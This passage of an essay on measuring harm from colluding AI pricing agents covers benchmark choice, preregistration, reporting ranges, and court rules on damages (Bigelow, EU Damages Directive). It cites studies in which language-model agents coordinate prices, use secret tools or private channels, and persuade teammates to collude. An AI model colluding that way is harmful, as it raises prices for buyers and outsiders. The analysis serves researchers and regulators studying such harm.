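| What do the sellers owe in damages? | The but-for world, without the unlawful conduct | 40 if all the coordination was unlawful, 44 if only the pooled data was | Buyers lose 448 or 216 |
| Should firms use the agents at all? | A world without the agents | 50 | Buyers gain 102 |
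| How much do buyers lose to market power of every kind? | Price-taking | 10 | Buyers lose 2,698 |
| How good could the market be? | The social optimum | 10 | Buyers and firms together lose 722 |

The answer to the third question also depends on what the regulator can do. If it can either ban the agents or stop them from coordinating, buyers do best when the agents stay and compete. A study that compared only the agents' actual price with the managers' price would miss this option.

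### Fixing the benchmark in advance

An investigator who picks the benchmark after seeing the prices can choose one that gives the answer they want. Researchers in medicine and psychology limit this freedom through preregistration, publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that experiments on AI agents need it too. Another run takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can easily try many versions and report only the one that worked.

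Vaccaro demonstrated the problem by running 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number seen earlier. The versions differed in details such as the model, the instructions and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

One objection is that any single registered version is arbitrary. Vaccaro replies that researchers can register a set of versions and a rule for combining the results, such as pooling them or reporting the worst case. That works for different wordings of the same prompt, but not for benchmarks used for different questions. Averaging a loss of 448 and a gain of 102 gives a loss of 173, which is not the figure that either the court or the regulator needs. It is better to register one main benchmark and list the others as alternatives.

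A plan for a market study should also specify who counts as an outsider, how the firms compete, where the cost estimate comes from and what to do if there are several equilibria. Investigators of real markets usually start after the data exist, too late to preregister a plan, but they can still choose the benchmark before they calculate the overcharge. In a lawsuit, a judge could ask both sides' experts to settle what the but-for world removes before either side estimates a price.

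Two recent studies of AI agents departed from their plans and reported it well. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) froze its plan but then ran the test with a different agent and a different outcome measure. It disclosed the change, reported that run as a null result, and later reran the test as planned. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) wrote down its hypotheses and thresholds in advance but never completed its own procedure for freezing them, so it calls its results exploratory.

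### Baselines in recent evaluations

The delegation experiment by Normann and colleagues is a good example of a baseline chosen in advance. They preregistered the experiment, and its design included a group in which people set every price. They also list the one-shot equilibrium prices and the minimum discount factors needed to sustain higher prices with a grim trigger, which are 1/4 for a price of 3 and 1/3 for a price of 4. A reader who prefers another benchmark can therefore recalculate the harm.

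Their baseline mattered because, by the fifth game, buyers paid less where the algorithm was available than where people set prices alone. The one-shot Nash price was lower still, so researchers determined to find harm could have switched to that baseline after seeing the result.

*Colosseum* is a weaker example because its reference point changes between experiments. Nakamura and colleagues first define collusion relative to the optimum, then substitute normal operation. Their private-channel experiment uses a team with only a public channel as the baseline. Their persuasion experiment uses a coalition that already colludes but doesn't try to persuade its teammates. Each comparison makes sense on its own, but together they don't provide a single measure of harm. A persuasion tactic that changes nothing relative to the colluding coalition would score zero, even if that coalition was already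 harming the team a lot.

The program that ran Lee's pricing experiment also calculated the Nash and monopoly benchmarks and stored them with each run. Other researchers could copy this simple precaution. It makes a later change of benchmark easier to spot, though it doesn't prove that Lee chose the benchmarks before seeing any results.

It is hard to say how common good practice is. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined public documentation for 635 tests of AI models. The documentation for the typical test contained only 10.7% of the information they looked for. Their tool doesn't record commitments made before a run, so we can't tell from it how many evaluators fixed a baseline in advance.

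### What to report with the main figure

Researchers should report the loss against at least one benchmark besides the main one, especially one that reverses the result. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* examines players' scores before and after a secret tool becomes available, as well as scores from games without one. Reporting only one of these comparisons could hide a disagreement between them.

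If the stage game has several equilibria, or the investigator isn't sure how the firms compete, the report should give a range of harm estimates. It should also state the period it covers and the sellers' and buyers' discount factors.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told language-model sellers how far ahead to plan and found that their patience can affect prices. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the one-shot Nash price, and a patient seller paired with a short-sighted one charged about 10% more. Two short-sighted sellers charged roughly the Nash price. This last result is a useful check on the benchmark because it shows that these agents reach the Nash price when they have little reason to cooperate.

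However, a percentage price increase does not measure what buyers lose. In the running example, a price 20% above the Nash level reduces consumer surplus by 25%.

Finally, the report should say what would reverse the sign of the result. For the two sellers, the most important fact is the cost of a unit. A complete report could read as follows:

> Coordination between the two sellers' agents cost buyers 448 a round, including 32 from purchases they no longer made. Over twelve monthly rounds, the loss was 5,090 at a monthly discount factor of 0.99 for buyers. The benchmark is 40, the price the same agents would charge if they competed. The investigators chose this comparison before they saw any prices. The figure of 40 assumes that a unit costs 10 and that the firms choose their quantities at the same time. If one firm commits first, the benchmark is 32.5 and the loss is 926 a round. If a unit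 costs 22, the loss is zero, and at any higher cost buyers gained. Buyers also gained 102 a round relative to the price of 50 that human managers charged, but that comparison is relevant to a ban on the agents, not to an order to stop coordinating. The sellers' discount factor is unknown, but it must be at least 0.29 to sustain the agents' coordinated price if they punish cheating permanently.

### Two kinds of error

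An investigator will condemn harmless conduct if the benchmark is too demanding and let harmful conduct pass if it is too lenient. The table shows both errors for an investigator who wants to know whether the agents are coordinating, in which case the correct benchmark is 40.

| Benchmark price | Where it comes from | Agents that compete and charge 40 | Agents that coordinate and charge 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
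| 10 | Price-taking | Buyers lose 2,250 | Buyers lose 2,698 |
| 36 | One-shot Nash, with the cost wrongly put at 4 | Buyers lose 248 | Buyers lose 696 |
| 40 | One-shot Nash, with the correct cost of 10 | No change | Buyers lose 448 |
| 48 | One-shot Nash, with the cost wrongly put at 22 | Buyers gain 448 | No change |
| 50 | Human managers | Buyers gain 550 | Buyers gain 102 |

The investigator would accuse competing agents of coordinating under either of the first two benchmarks and fail to detect coordination under either of the last two. The right kind of benchmark can therefore produce either error if the cost estimate is wrong.

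Allowing a margin of error makes the investigator less likely to act against competing agents by mistake, but more likely to miss coordinating ones. Suppose the investigator acts only if the price is more than 5 above the benchmark. If the investigator puts the agents' cost at 4, the benchmark is 36, and competing agents that charge 40 are within the margin. But if the investigator puts the cost at 16, the benchmark is 44, and coordinating agents that charge 48 are within the margin too.

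The margin allowed should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a regulator wrongly bans agents that compete, buyers go back to paying 50 and lose 550 a round. If it wrongly orders those agents to stop coordinating, buyers may lose very little, since there was no coordination to stop. A regulator should therefore demand stronger evidence before banning agents than before ordering them to stop coordinating.

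### How courts divide the risk

Courts have long had to award damages without knowing exactly what would have happened otherwise. The main American rule comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures, Inc.* (1946). The owners of a Chicago cinema sued film distributors and rival cinema operators over a conspiracy that let the rivals show new films first.

The owners offered two estimates of their losses over five years. The first was $115,982, the amount by which a comparable rival that received films a week earlier had out-earned them after paying for films. The second was $125,659, the fall in their own receipts since the years before double features used up the films they had been able to show first. The jury awarded $120,000, which the law tripled. An appeals court overturned the award because nobody could prove what the cinema would have earned without the conspiracy.

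The Supreme Court restored it. The Court held that a jury may make a "just and reasonable estimate" but may not guess, and that the wrongdoer must bear the risk of uncertainty its own wrong created. Otherwise, a conspiracy that left no trace of normal competition would be the hardest to punish.

The two estimates were only about 8% apart, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because neither comparison showed a market without the conspiracy. The rival cinema was part of the same distribution system, which had also existed in the earlier years.

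Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented. He agreed that wrongdoers should bear uncertainty about the amount of a loss, but thought the owners still had to prove they had suffered one. He thought they had not proved this, because distributors acting independently might have treated the cinema just as badly.

In the running example, buyers who have proved that unlawful coordination hurt them could rely on *Bigelow* if the evidence leaves open whether they lost 448 or 926. The case helps them less if the dispute is about whether to compare 48 with 40 or with 50, because that choice determines whether they lost anything.

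The defendants in *Bigelow* similarly argued that the conspiracy might have benefited the cinema overall by keeping ticket prices high. The Court rejected this argument, partly because the jury could have found that distributors set minimum prices individually rather than as part of the conspiracy. By similar reasoning, the two sellers should not be able to subtract the benefits of cheaper production from the harm of coordination, unless the coordination made production cheaper.

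European law gives victims of cartels more help. Article 17 of the EU's Damages Directive sets rules like Spain's for all member states. It presumes that cartels cause harm and lets courts estimate the amount once a claimant has established harm. Hornkohl explains in *The Presumption of Harm in EU Private Enforcement* that the presumption reverses the burden of proof. It covers whether there was harm, not how much.

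The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Actions for damages for infringements of the competition law provisions* (2026) describes two limits on these rules. In a 2023 case about a truck cartel, the Court held that judges must check whether the claimant asked for the evidence it was entitled to request before they estimate the harm. If the harm is impossible to calculate because of the claimant's inaction, the judge may not estimate it. In January 2026 the Court confirmed that the presumption of harm covers cartels between competitors but not restrictions agreed between firms at different levels of a supply chain. Buyers who can prove only that each seller had an agreement with the same software vendor might therefore have to prove harm themselves.

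None of these rules protects outsiders when no court has found a violation. If a firm tests its own agents against too lenient a benchmark and a regulator accepts the result, outsiders bear the loss. In the running example, buyers would lose 448 a round and each firm would earn an extra 88. A regulator should choose the benchmark itself, or at least require the firm to publish outsiders' losses as measured against the alternative benchmarks.
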